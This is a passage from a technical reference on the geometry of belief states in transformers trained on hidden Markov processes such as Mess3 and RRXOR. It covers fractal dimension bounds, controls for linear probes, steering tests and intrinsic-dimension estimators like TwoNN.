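All three quantities come from a single long simulation. Jurgens and Crutchfield average the next-token entropy along the sequence to get h. For the exponents, they track two perpendicular vectors along with the belief. At each step, they apply the map's derivative to the vectors, record how much they shrink, and make them perpendicular again. Successive beliefs are correlated, so the errors fall more slowly than they would for independent samples. Jurgens and Crutchfield estimate that 1% accuracy takes about 10,000 times as many steps as the correlation takes to fade.

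The result is an information dimension, which weights each region by how often the belief visits it. Box counting divides the triangle into small boxes and counts the occupied ones, giving a box visited once the same weight as one visited often. The information and box-counting dimensions are equal for the symmetric Sierpinski triangle but can differ in general.

### Why overlap makes the formula an upper bound

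The argument assumes that different strings lead to different patches. If two strings lead to the same patch, the entropy rate counts that patch twice, so the formula overestimates the dimension.

The two-state process in the first section shows how this can happen. Its tokens are right 80% of the time, and the belief in B stays between 0.13 and 0.87. After a 0 it lies between 0.13 and 0.60, and after a 1 between 0.40 and 0.87. These ranges overlap and cover the whole interval, so the belief set is a solid segment. If the tokens were right 95% of the time, they would separate the beliefs that follow them into two ranges, 0.10 to 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.90. Each range would have a smaller gap inside it, and so on at every scale, which would make the belief set a fractal like a Cantor set.

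Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, correct for the double counting. Their ambiguity rate measures the uncertainty about the previous belief and the latest token, given the current belief. It is zero when each belief can be reached in only one way, and subtracting it from the entropy rate h gives the rate at which new beliefs appear. In a two-state example with three tokens, the entropy rate is 1.560 bits and the ambiguity rate is 0.450 bits. The corrected dimension is 0.98, whereas dividing the uncorrected entropy rate by the same exponent would give about 1.38, and a set on a line can't have a dimension above 1. The correction follows from the patch-counting argument in one dimension, but they offer it as a conjecture for triangles and larger simplexes and leave an efficient way to compute it in those cases to later work.

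The formula's error can be as large as 2, the dimension of the whole space. Jurgens and Crutchfield computed the formula for 250,000 versions of Mess3 with different values of x and the emission accuracy. When the accuracy is 1/3, tokens carry no information, so the three maps are identical and the belief never moves from the centre. The true dimension is then zero, but the formula gives 2 for x below 0.15. When x is 1/3, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so there are only three possible beliefs and the formula correctly gives zero. For most versions between these extremes, the overlap is small or absent, and Jurgens and Crutchfield suggest that the error is then small too.

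In the standard Mess3, the triangles overlap somewhat. After a long run of Bs, a single A moves the belief to about (0.395, 0.570, 0.035), which still gives B the highest probability. A single B after a long run of As gives the mirror image, (0.570, 0.395, 0.035). The A triangle therefore extends past the near corner of the B triangle, and each triangle shares about a seventh of its area with each neighbour. The limit set fills only part of each triangle, so the overlap doesn't prove that any two strings give the same belief, but it is a good reason to treat the formula's value as an upper bound.

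### A number for Mess3

Jurgens and Crutchfield plot the formula's value across the Mess3 family but don't give it for the standard parameters. The rough hand estimate that follows is this reference's own.

The entropy of the next token given the last three tokens is 0.798, which is an upper bound on h. The entropy given the hidden state from two tokens ago and the tokens since is 0.787, which is a lower bound. So h is about 0.79.

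The sum of the exponents follows from a convenient property of the update rule. When the observer sees x, small areas near the belief η change by a factor of det T(x) / p³, where p is the probability of the token. The average of −log p is h by definition. Averaging the logarithm of the whole factor gives

λ₁ + λ₂ = log det T(A) + 3h ≈ −5.67 + 2.37 = −3.30,

where any of the three matrices would do, since their determinants are equal. The slower direction can account for at most half of this, so |λ₁| is at most 1.65. Averaging the weakest possible contraction at each step over the patterns in the table puts |λ₁| above roughly 1.3. Since h is smaller than either value, the first case of the formula applies, and the dimension is between 0.79 / 1.65 and 0.79 / 1.3. That is about 0.5 to 0.6, and overlap could only lower it.

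This is surprisingly low for a figure that seems to cover most of a triangle, but it agrees with the table. A typical token shrinks distances to about a fifth to a quarter of their previous size, but adds much less new detail than an even three-way choice would, because it usually repeats the previous token.

Box counting should give a much higher number. The 27 triangles at depth three have a combined area of 88% of the full triangle, counting overlaps more than once, down from 93% at depth two. This slow decrease suggests a box-counting dimension well above one. Anyone comparing a dimension estimated from sampled activations with the dimension of Mess3 should therefore say which dimension they mean. The information dimension is the closer match, because activations are sampled according to the process's probabilities.

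### Finite belief sets

Some belief sets are not fractals, including that of the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), which Shai and colleagues also used. RRXOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ, and repeats. It has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two after it (one for each value), and two after the second bit (one for each value of the third, which is already determined).

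In each state of RRXOR, the token determines the next state. Once an observer knows the state, they therefore always know it, and until then the possible states can only merge or be ruled out. RRXOR has 36 belief states, including five in which the observer is certain of the state. They span all four dimensions of a five-cornered simplex, but their fractal dimension is zero because the set is finite. RRXOR's belief states therefore span more dimensions than Mess3's but have no fine structure, so they test a dictionary in a different way. A dictionary with 36 latents could represent the set without loss by giving each belief state its own latent.

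Some belief sets are countably infinite, which places them between the finite sets and the fractals. In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a two-state process that Jurgens and Crutchfield analyse, one of the tokens reveals the hidden state. The belief then depends only on how many tokens have passed since that token last appeared, so the set is a sequence of points converging to a limit. Its dimension is also zero.

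### Quantum-type belief sets

Hidden Markov models are a special case of generalized hidden Markov models, which keep the same update rule but don't require the entries of η and T(x) to be probabilities. Some entries may be negative, as long as every token sequence still has a valid probability. The vector η then no longer gives the probability of each hidden state. Shai and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*) call it a predictive vector because it still contains all the information the past gives about the future.

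Models based on quantum mechanics belong to this class. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, is a point in a ball called the Bloch ball, and measurements move the point. The Bloch Walk, one of the processes in their experiments, is named after this ball. It has four tokens and a three-dimensional predictive vector. Once normalised, the vector lies in a plane, as it does for Mess3, and Shai and colleagues describe the process's geometry as fractal too.

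But a plane intersects a ball in a disc, which has no corners to use as dictionary directions, since every point on its rim is equally extreme. Three latents could still reconstruct the set from a triangle drawn around it, but nothing in the process favours one such triangle over another. So even if the dictionary captures the set compactly, there is no obvious way to judge whether its latents are meaningful.

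Such models can also be much smaller than ordinary hidden Markov models that generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Riechers and colleagues, which found that transformers represent the smaller model. The span dimension to look for is therefore that of the smallest generalized model, which could be lower than the number of states in an ordinary hidden Markov model would suggest.

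### Independent processes and curved surfaces

A belief set can be curved even when each of its parts is flat. Suppose two independent two-state processes run side by side, and an observer gives the first a probability p of being in its first state and the second a probability q. The joint belief over the four combinations is

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

These beliefs lie on a saddle-shaped surface within a tetrahedron, where the product of the first and last entries always equals the product of the middle two. The corners (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are on this surface, but their midpoint, (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), is not. At the midpoint, the observer would be sure that the two processes were in matching states without knowing which, and observing two independent processes never produces such a correlation.

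The surface is two-dimensional but spans all three dimensions of the tetrahedron. The gap between the surface's dimension and the number of dimensions it spans grows quickly with larger processes. Two independent copies of Mess3 have nine joint states, and their joint beliefs lie on a four-dimensional surface that spans eight dimensions. The information dimension of the joint beliefs is the sum of the two copies' information dimensions, which is at most about 1.2 by the estimate above.

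Shai and colleagues prove that flattening such a surface loses no information. A linear map takes the joint belief to the separate beliefs, which are (p, q) in the two-state case, and this map is reversible on the surface. The result requires only that the processes be independent given the tokens, and beliefs that start out slightly correlated gradually return to the surface as tokens arrive. Any process with independent parts therefore has two correct belief sets, one curved and one flat, with different span dimensions. The transformers in their experiments learned the flat one, so a dictionary trained on those activations has to capture a sum of small flat sets, and comparing it with the joint simplex would be a mistake.

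## Confirming that a trained network holds the belief set

Researchers usually check whether a network has learned a belief set by fitting a linear probe, a linear map plus a constant, to predict the exact belief from the activations.

### The original experiments

Shai and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. For every input string, they computed the exact belief b and recorded the network's activation vector a. They then chose a matrix W and a vector c to minimise the sum of

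‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

over all the strings.

The experiment used two transformers, one trained on Mess3 and the other on RRXOR. Each had four layers, one attention head per layer, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. In the Mess3 network, the probe recovered the fractal from the last layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The triangle formed gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the network's prediction loss. A probe fitted to a random 20% of the strings did about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the refitted probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. So a linear map can't produce a fractal from arbitrary points in 64 dimensions.

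Shuffling is a weak control, though, because it breaks every connection between the beliefs and the input. A belief depends mostly on the last few tokens, so almost any record of those tokens would score better than the shuffled control. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same control on large pre-trained models. It attributes an odd trend in the scores for four-token strings to the fact that such short strings produce few distinct beliefs.

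### What any good predictor must contain

For Mess3, a good fit at the last layer is less surprising than it looks, because the network has to output next-token probabilities, and these are linear functions of the belief. The network computes the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a shared constant, by rescaling the last layer's activations and applying a linear map.

Taking logarithms bends the triangle only mildly, because the probabilities stay between about 0.12 and 0.77. In a calculation not taken from the paper, a linear map from the ideal scores back to the beliefs has an R² of 0.99 over three-token strings, weighted by frequency. Any network that predicts Mess3 almost perfectly will therefore contain something close to the belief set at its output, regardless of what the earlier layers compute.

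RRXOR is a better test of whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next token. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. The probe failed on each layer of the RRXOR network alone, including the last, but worked when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers.

The distances between pairs of recovered beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not those between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network evidently keeps information that only later predictions will use. The last layer does not need that information, because later positions read from earlier layers through attention.

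Researchers usually train an SAE on a single layer. An SAE trained on the last layer of the RRXOR network would miss the belief set, however well designed it was.

Training doesn't have to produce a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but a linear probe can't recover the belief geometry from it.

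### The fractal that attention builds first

The choice of layer matters for Mess3 too. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* traces how a one-layer transformer arrives at the belief set. Exact updating is a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Attention can't work that way, because it handles all earlier tokens at once. It settles for a sum:

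r = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π)

Here π is the uniform belief, zₙ is the token n places back, and b(z) is the belief of an observer who has seen only z. Each token contributes a correction, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step because the hidden state may have changed since.

In one of the paper's settings, x is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55, and a state emits its own token with probability 0.6. After an A and then a B, the sum gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The network's next component, a small feedforward network called an MLP, transforms the fractal formed by these sums into the fractal of exact beliefs.

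The two fractals look clearly different in a plot, but R² hardly distinguishes them. In another calculation that is not from the paper, a linear map from the sums to the exact beliefs has an R² of 0.98 over three-token strings in this setting. Someone who probed the activations straight after attention could easily report a belief set that the network had not yet computed. A dictionary trained on those activations would be reconstructing the wrong fractal.

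The formula matches the activations closely when the emission accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range. It can't be right as it stands for the standard Mess3, which has an accuracy of 0.85, because it would give state A a probability of 1.29 after two As in a row.

A network can also miss the belief set because of its architecture. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so successive corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one attention head learned a distorted version of the set and made worse predictions. Adding a second head, which contributed in the opposite direction, fixed the problem.

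In the setting above, the paper reports that the best-fitting plane captures only 77% of the variance in the final activations, and that a third dimension brings the total to 98%. The belief plane can't capture more than the best-fitting plane, so at least 23% of the variance an SAE has to reconstruct lies outside the belief plane.

### Several processes at once

When a process has independent parts, the probe also has to distinguish a joint belief set from separate belief sets for each part. In the 2026 experiments by Shai and colleagues, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks ran side by side. Each emitted a hidden sub-token, and every combination of the five sub-tokens had its own token, which made 433 tokens including a start-of-sequence marker. The network received only token numbers, with no indication that tokens stood for combinations.

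Shai and colleagues distinguished the 242-dimensional joint representation from the ten-dimensional factored one by counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. The joint representation would need 135. The activations needed about 100 before training and 11 after. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

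To locate each part, the researchers held four of the sub-token sequences fixed, varied the fifth, and applied PCA to the resulting changes in the activations. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they were nearly orthogonal. The overlap between subspaces, measured on the two leading directions of each, fell markedly during training for all ten pairs.

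The output may partly explain this preference. The probability of a combined token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A Mess3 sub-token has three possible values and a Bloch Walk sub-token has four, so the scores for all 432 ordinary tokens vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions. That count isn't from the paper, but it fits the paper's finding that the trained embedding matrix has about 12 important directions. The experiment also can't show whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next token, because each part's belief corresponds one-to-one with its next sub-token probabilities.

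The parts don't need to be fully independent. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of those before it. The processes were still independent given the tokens, and the network again settled at ten dimensions.

Random noise is more disruptive. Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some tokens with other tokens. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a replaced token gives no evidence about any of the five processes. This makes the beliefs about the processes correlated, so a factored representation loses some information. At every noise level, the networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded slowly as training reduced the remaining prediction error. The right belief set for judging a dictionary can therefore depend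 on how long the network has trained.

Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, but less strongly. A network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, and one with 64 used about 16.

### Untrained networks and recent tokens

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on three versions of a process with four hidden states and six tokens. The tokens reveal the hidden state clearly in the easy version, less clearly in the medium version and barely in the hard version. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.925 on the easy version, 0.849 on the medium and 0.777 on the hard.

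X then fitted the same kind of probe to untrained networks of the same design, and directly to the last four tokens, without a network. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and recovered beliefs, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
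| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and a probe on the four tokens did better than a probe on the trained network every time. An untrained transformer mixes recent tokens in a random but fixed way, and a probe with 64 inputs can often find a useful combination. The hidden states in this process also change quickly, so old tokens matter little. If each token shifts the belief only slightly, as in the hard version, the shifts are nearly additive, and a linear function of recent tokens gives the belief almost exactly.

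The networks had very little training, however. Each learned from 1,200 sequences and stopped once its loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) In the hard version, a network could meet that target by ignoring its context and outputting the overall token frequencies, because knowing the hidden state exactly would improve next-token prediction by only about 0.019 nats, as calculated from the published matrices. The trained networks' excess loss was 0.0190 nats, so they were probably doing no better than a network that outputs those frequencies. The hard version therefore can't show what a competent predictor represents. In the medium version, knowing the state improves prediction by about 0.36 nats, so the lack of any benefit from training is harder to dismiss.

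X's other test did show a benefit from training there. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched them to the hidden states, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. These frequencies diverged from the true transition probabilities by 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones, and the trained network had the lower divergence in all five runs. In the easy version, the two were about equal (0.114 and 0.120), and in the hard version, neither was clearly better than random labels.

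X also repeated the clustering with a small SAE of 128 latents. The divergence was 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416 for the three versions, compared with 0.114, 0.221 and 0.360 for the raw activations, so the SAE didn't help. This is weak evidence about belief geometry, because the SAE was trained for only two passes over activations from 480 sequences and the score depends on sorting points into four groups. Even a dictionary that spanned the whole tetrahedron of beliefs would not necessarily sort them better.

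The effect of training is much clearer for other processes. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, probed transformers and several kinds of recurrent network trained on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and a third process called Moon. Untrained networks fitted the true beliefs poorly in every case. For the Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs. The probe took the activations of all layers as input, which should have made it easier for an untrained network to do well by chance.

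Riechers and colleagues also tested a rival explanation based on recent tokens. An observer who assumes only the last three tokens matter would hold different beliefs from an ideal observer. They fitted probes to both sets of beliefs and compared the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs with the angles between the originals. The R² was at least 0.99 for the ideal beliefs on all three processes. For the three-token beliefs, it was between 0.5 and 0.88 on Mess3, and lower on the other two.

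The two sets of results are compatible. Whether an untrained network passes the test depends on how much the beliefs differ from a simple sum over recent tokens, and the beliefs in X's process seem close to such a sum. The amount of training probably matters too. The safest process for testing dictionaries is one on which the untrained network clearly fails.

### Readable but unused directions

Even in a trained network, a probe may read the belief from directions that have no effect on the network's predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, checked this on the original Mess3 network. They made the smallest change to the activations that would move a fitted probe's reading from one belief to another. If the network uses those directions, its next-token probabilities should change to match the new belief.

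Steering with an ordinary least-squares probe, like the one in the 2024 paper, barely moved the network's output, even though the probe read the beliefs nearly perfectly, with an error of 0.0001. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty on large weights, steered the output well despite a reading error about 40 times higher. The error in the steered predictions was 0.002 with the ridge probe and 0.214 with the ordinary probe.

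The cause is a known weakness of least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, var is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0, so a direction with almost no variance can receive an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. That is about the size of a computer's rounding error. The activations came from the network's final normalisation step, which subtracts each vector's mean and so leaves one direction constant, and this may well be the direction the probe seized on.

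The problem did not show up on held-out strings, where the ordinary probe still had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error.

The belief set could still be real despite this result, since the ridge probe found directions that work. The result concerns only the last step before the output, where a single linear map produces the scores for three tokens. At most two directions there can affect the prediction, and they carry the logarithms of the probabilities. This would explain why the triangle looked distorted when Emneby and colleagues reconstructed it from the directions with the greatest effect. Testing whether earlier layers compute with undistorted beliefs would require editing those layers.

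An SAE's reconstruction loss weights each direction by its variance, so an SAE will ignore directions along which the activations barely vary. Comparing it with a least-squares probe that relies on those directions is unfair, because the SAE can't match the probe and the shortfall would look like a failure of the dictionary. A better benchmark is a ridge probe whose penalty is chosen by how well the probe steers the network.

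### Controls for a claim of learned geometry

A high R² is therefore only a starting point. To claim that a network has learned a belief set, a researcher needs to show that the fit beats specific alternatives:

- **An untrained network.** It should have the same design, and the probe should have the same inputs and penalty. The gap between the two scores measures what training added.
- **A network trained on altered data.** A control like Jerpelea's, which scrambles the order of the hidden states, separates knowledge of the current state from knowledge of the transitions. An untrained network can't do that.
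- **Recent tokens alone.** The history should grow until the score stops improving, because a fixed length such as four may be too short for a slow process.
- **Rival shapes.** These include the next-token probabilities and the sum that attention builds. The comparison should concentrate on strings for which the shapes disagree, since an average over all strings hides the difference.
- **Edits to the activations.** Moving the represented belief should change the predictions by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

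The data-generating process also needs checking. If an observer who ignored the belief would get closer to the optimal loss than the network does, training gave the network little incentive to learn the belief set, and we shouldn't expect a dictionary to find it.

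## Estimating dimension from activations

Researchers can only probe for beliefs that someone has already computed. Estimating the dimension of a set of activations requires only the activations, so it also works on a language model whose belief set is unknown. But "dimension" can refer to several quantities, and every estimator is sensitive to things other than the shape of the set.

### Variance and span

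PCA measures the span dimension. It ranks perpendicular directions by the variance of the activations along them, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and the first k directions hold a share

(s₁ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D)

of the total, where D is the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates in each activation. The usual summary is the smallest k for which the share reaches some threshold, such as 95%.

PCA gives a dimension of two for the exact beliefs of Mess3, as it would for a disc or a solid triangle, so it can't detect a fractal. It can also miss a belief plane if other things in the activations vary much more.

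*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that covariance rank, effective rank and intrinsic dimension are different quantities and need not agree. It treats how they depend on the choice of hidden basis as a separate question. Rotating the residual stream changes none of them. Stretching some directions changes each direction's share of the variance but not the true intrinsic dimension, although it can change an estimate from a finite sample.

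### Counting close pairs

For fractals, the classic measure is the correlation dimension. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, describes the method, which Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published in 1983. Take N points and compute the fraction of pairs that are closer than a distance r:

C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r) / (N(N − 1)/2)

If C(r) grows in proportion to r^d, d is the correlation dimension, which is the slope of log C(r) against log r. Doubling r doubles the number of close pairs on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and triples it on an evenly weighted Sierpinski triangle, so the triangle's dimension is again log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.585.

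Theiler (1990) points out in *Estimating fractal dimension* that N points give about N²/2 distances, so C(r) covers a wider range of scales than box counting, which can't have more occupied boxes than points. Instead of fitting a line, Floris Takens's method takes all pairs closer than some cutoff R and estimates the dimension as one divided by the average of ln(R/r), where r is the distance between the two points in a pair.

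A region that the process visits with probability p contributes p² of the pairs, so the correlation dimension gives even more weight to dense regions than the information dimension does, and can't exceed it. The earlier estimate put the information dimension of Mess3 at no more than about 0.6, so its correlation dimension should also be at most about 0.6.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

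Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, work outwards from each point instead. If the points around x are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch, the number within a distance t grows as t^d. Let r_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The most likely value of d is then

d(x) = (k − 1) / Σ ln(r_k / r_j)

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1. The variance of this local estimate is roughly d²/(k − 3), so a small k gives scattered values, while a large k reaches into regions where the density may have changed. Levina and Bickel average over all points and over k from 10 to 20. In their tests on spheres, the correlation dimension had slightly less bias, but its standard deviation was at least ten times as high.

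*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is constant, the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds a value m ≥ 1 with probability m^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The density cancels out, as long as it is roughly constant as far as the second neighbour.

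Facco and colleagues estimate d by fitting a straight line to the logarithms, after discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios. A few isolated points can otherwise dominate the fit. On a 20-dimensional data set with many outliers, discarding them moved the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. The maximum-likelihood version needs no fitting:

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

This is the Levina–Bickel formula with k = 2, pooled over all the points. The table shows the calculation for five points with invented distances.

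| Point | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 3.0 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 4.0 | 1.386 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 1.1 | 0.095 |

The logarithms add up to about 3.17, so the estimate is 5 / 3.17 ≈ 1.58. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut, ln 2 / ln μ, where μ is the median ratio. The median here is 1.5, so the shortcut gives 1.71.

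It would be a mistake to conclude from the dimension estimate that the activations form a Sierpinski triangle. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√N for N points, which is 45% for five points and 1% for 10,000. The estimate depends only on the ratios of neighbour distances, so multiplying every distance by ten does not change it. Ratios close to one indicate a high dimension, because a point in a high-dimensional cloud has many neighbours at nearly the same distance.

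### What goes wrong on a noisy fractal

Noise is the most familiar problem. Grassberger describes the ideal case, in which the slope of log C(r) equals the true dimension at scales above the noise level and the dimension of the whole space below it. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions and added a little Gaussian noise. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99, although the curve is one-dimensional.

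More data makes this worse, because the distances between nearest neighbours shrink to the scale of the noise. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of two, and larger subsamples gave higher estimates.

A trained transformer returns the same activation every time it reads the same string, so the "noise" is really everything else the activation stores, such as the token's position or a record of recent tokens. Small variations add up over many coordinates. Suppose that each of 64 coordinates varies independently with standard deviation σ. Two activations with identical beliefs are then typically σ√(2 × 64) ≈ 11σ apart. If the belief triangle has sides of length 1 and σ is 0.001, the noise hides any detail finer than about 0.011. A typical token in Mess3 shrinks distances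 to between a fifth and a quarter, so only about three levels of the fractal remain visible. (This calculation and the others in this subsection are not from any of the papers.)

A finite context also makes the activations depart from the ideal fractal. A network that reads ten Mess3 tokens has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distinct activations at the last position, one for each possible string. As Theiler notes, a finite set of points has dimension zero, so the slope must eventually fall to zero as r shrinks. For Mess3 this happens only at very small r. At the contraction rates estimated earlier, ten tokens typically locate the belief to within roughly a millionth of the triangle's width or less, far below any realistic noise level.

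Repeated strings cause problems sooner. Ten As in a row make up about 2.6% of ten-token strings, so a sample of 10,000 contains roughly 260 identical copies. For those points, r₁ and r₂ are both zero, so TwoNN's ratio is undefined. Removing the duplicates makes the formula usable but reduces the weight of the most common beliefs, so the result no longer estimates the correlation or information dimension.

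Listing every string once also makes TwoNN fail, because the method assumes a random sample and a complete list is too regular. In the process that starts at the centre and repeatedly moves halfway to a corner, every point then has at least two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance. The ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first is therefore always one, its logarithm is zero, and TwoNN returns an infinite dimension for a set whose dimension is 1.585.

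The gaps in a fractal also make the slope oscillate. For the Cantor set, it is possible to work out C(r) exactly:

| r | 1/3 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(r) | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |

The slope is 0.41 between the first two columns and 1.00 between 5/9 and 2/3. Over the whole range from 1/3 to 1, it is 0.63, the true dimension (log 2 / log 3). The pattern repeats every time r shrinks by a factor of three, so a fit over a short range can give almost any slope between 0.41 and 1.00. Theiler advises fitting over several periods. In Mess3, the contraction varies from step to step, which should blur the oscillation but may not remove it.

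Finally, the dimensions of independent factors add. Two activations are close only if they are close in every factor, so the factors' probabilities of being close multiply and the exponents add. Three independent copies of Mess3 in one residual stream would give a dimension of up to about 1.8, which is hard to tell from a single process with that dimension. An irrelevant quantity that varies smoothly adds one to the dimension, but only at distances smaller than its own range, so different factors can appear at different scales.

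### Plotting the estimate against scale

A single estimate could come from any of these effects. They occur at different distances, however, so a plot of the slope against r can separate them. For a noisy fractal, the plot should have four parts:

| Distance r | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| Larger than the whole set | Zero, because C(r) already includes every pair |
| Between the size of the set and the noise level | Oscillates around the fractal's dimension |
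| Below the noise level | Rises towards the number of noisy directions |
| Below the smallest gap between distinct activations | Zero |

TwoNN can produce a similar plot. Facco and colleagues apply it to random subsamples, since neighbours are further apart when there are fewer points, and look for a plateau where the estimate stops changing. In a set of 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, the plateau was at 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images, while the full set gave a higher value. Denti and colleagues instead keep all the data and use an estimator called Gride, which compares the distances to more remote neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd.

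The plateau may be short. In the example with σ = 0.001, it could cover at most two powers of ten in r, and boundary effects would shorten it further. The sample also has to be large enough. Theiler suggests that the number of points needed grows about tenfold with each added dimension, but stresses how uncertain such rules are. By this rule, collecting enough points is easy for a belief set of dimension 0.6 but impractical for one of dimension 20.

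Another problem is that points close together in a sequence may be neighbours for that reason alone. Theiler leaves such pairs out of the count. Grassberger writes that much of the literature using the algorithm is questionable, because it is so easy to run that authors underestimated problems like these.

### Projecting onto the probe's plane

Projecting the activations onto the plane found by a linear probe removes most of the noise. With two noisy coordinates instead of 64, the typical distance between two points with the same belief drops from about 11σ to 2σ. For Mess3, that reveals roughly one more level of detail. The projection also keeps the slope from rising above two at scales below the noise level.

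The drawback is that the probe is fitted to place the activations as close as possible to the known fractal, so finding the fractal's dimension in the projected points is not independent evidence that the network has learned it. The same procedure should therefore be run on an untrained network, with a separate probe fitted to its activations.

The plane with the most variance is an alternative that doesn't use the beliefs, but it may not be the belief plane. The dimension in the full space is the fairer test of whether a fractal is present. The projected dimension is a narrower test of how much fine detail survives if the plane is the right one.

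### Measurements in language models

Estimates of dimension for language model activations are far below the size of the residual stream. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN values of 19 to 22 for six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used samples of 10,000 text sequences and found that the estimate peaks in the middle layers of every model it tested.

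Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give good reasons not to read these numbers as the dimension of the model's belief geometry. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and such maps can't raise the dimension of a set. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers. The exact dimension of a language model's activations is zero, for the same reason as in the ten-token network.

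Schulte and Rügamer trace the rise to neighbour distances: in the early layers, near and distant neighbours move away by similar amounts, so the ratios of their distances approach one. The estimates also closely follow an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, so in practice TwoNN may be measuring something close to what PCA measures.

Their theorem applies in the limit as distances go to zero, so it does not rule out dimension estimates at a stated scale. A layer can magnify a variation that was previously too small to matter at a given distance, and the dimension at that distance then really increases.

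The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, first found that activations at nouns had a higher dimension than those at prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, the order reversed. Activations for the same word form a cluster, so a small neighbourhood contains one word in many contexts and a large one contains many words. With N samples and neighbourhoods of k points, the estimate starts to shift from single-word to many-word neighbourhoods at N/k distinct words. For 10,000 samples and k = 128, that is about 78 words. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it matched the transition at all six scales they tested.

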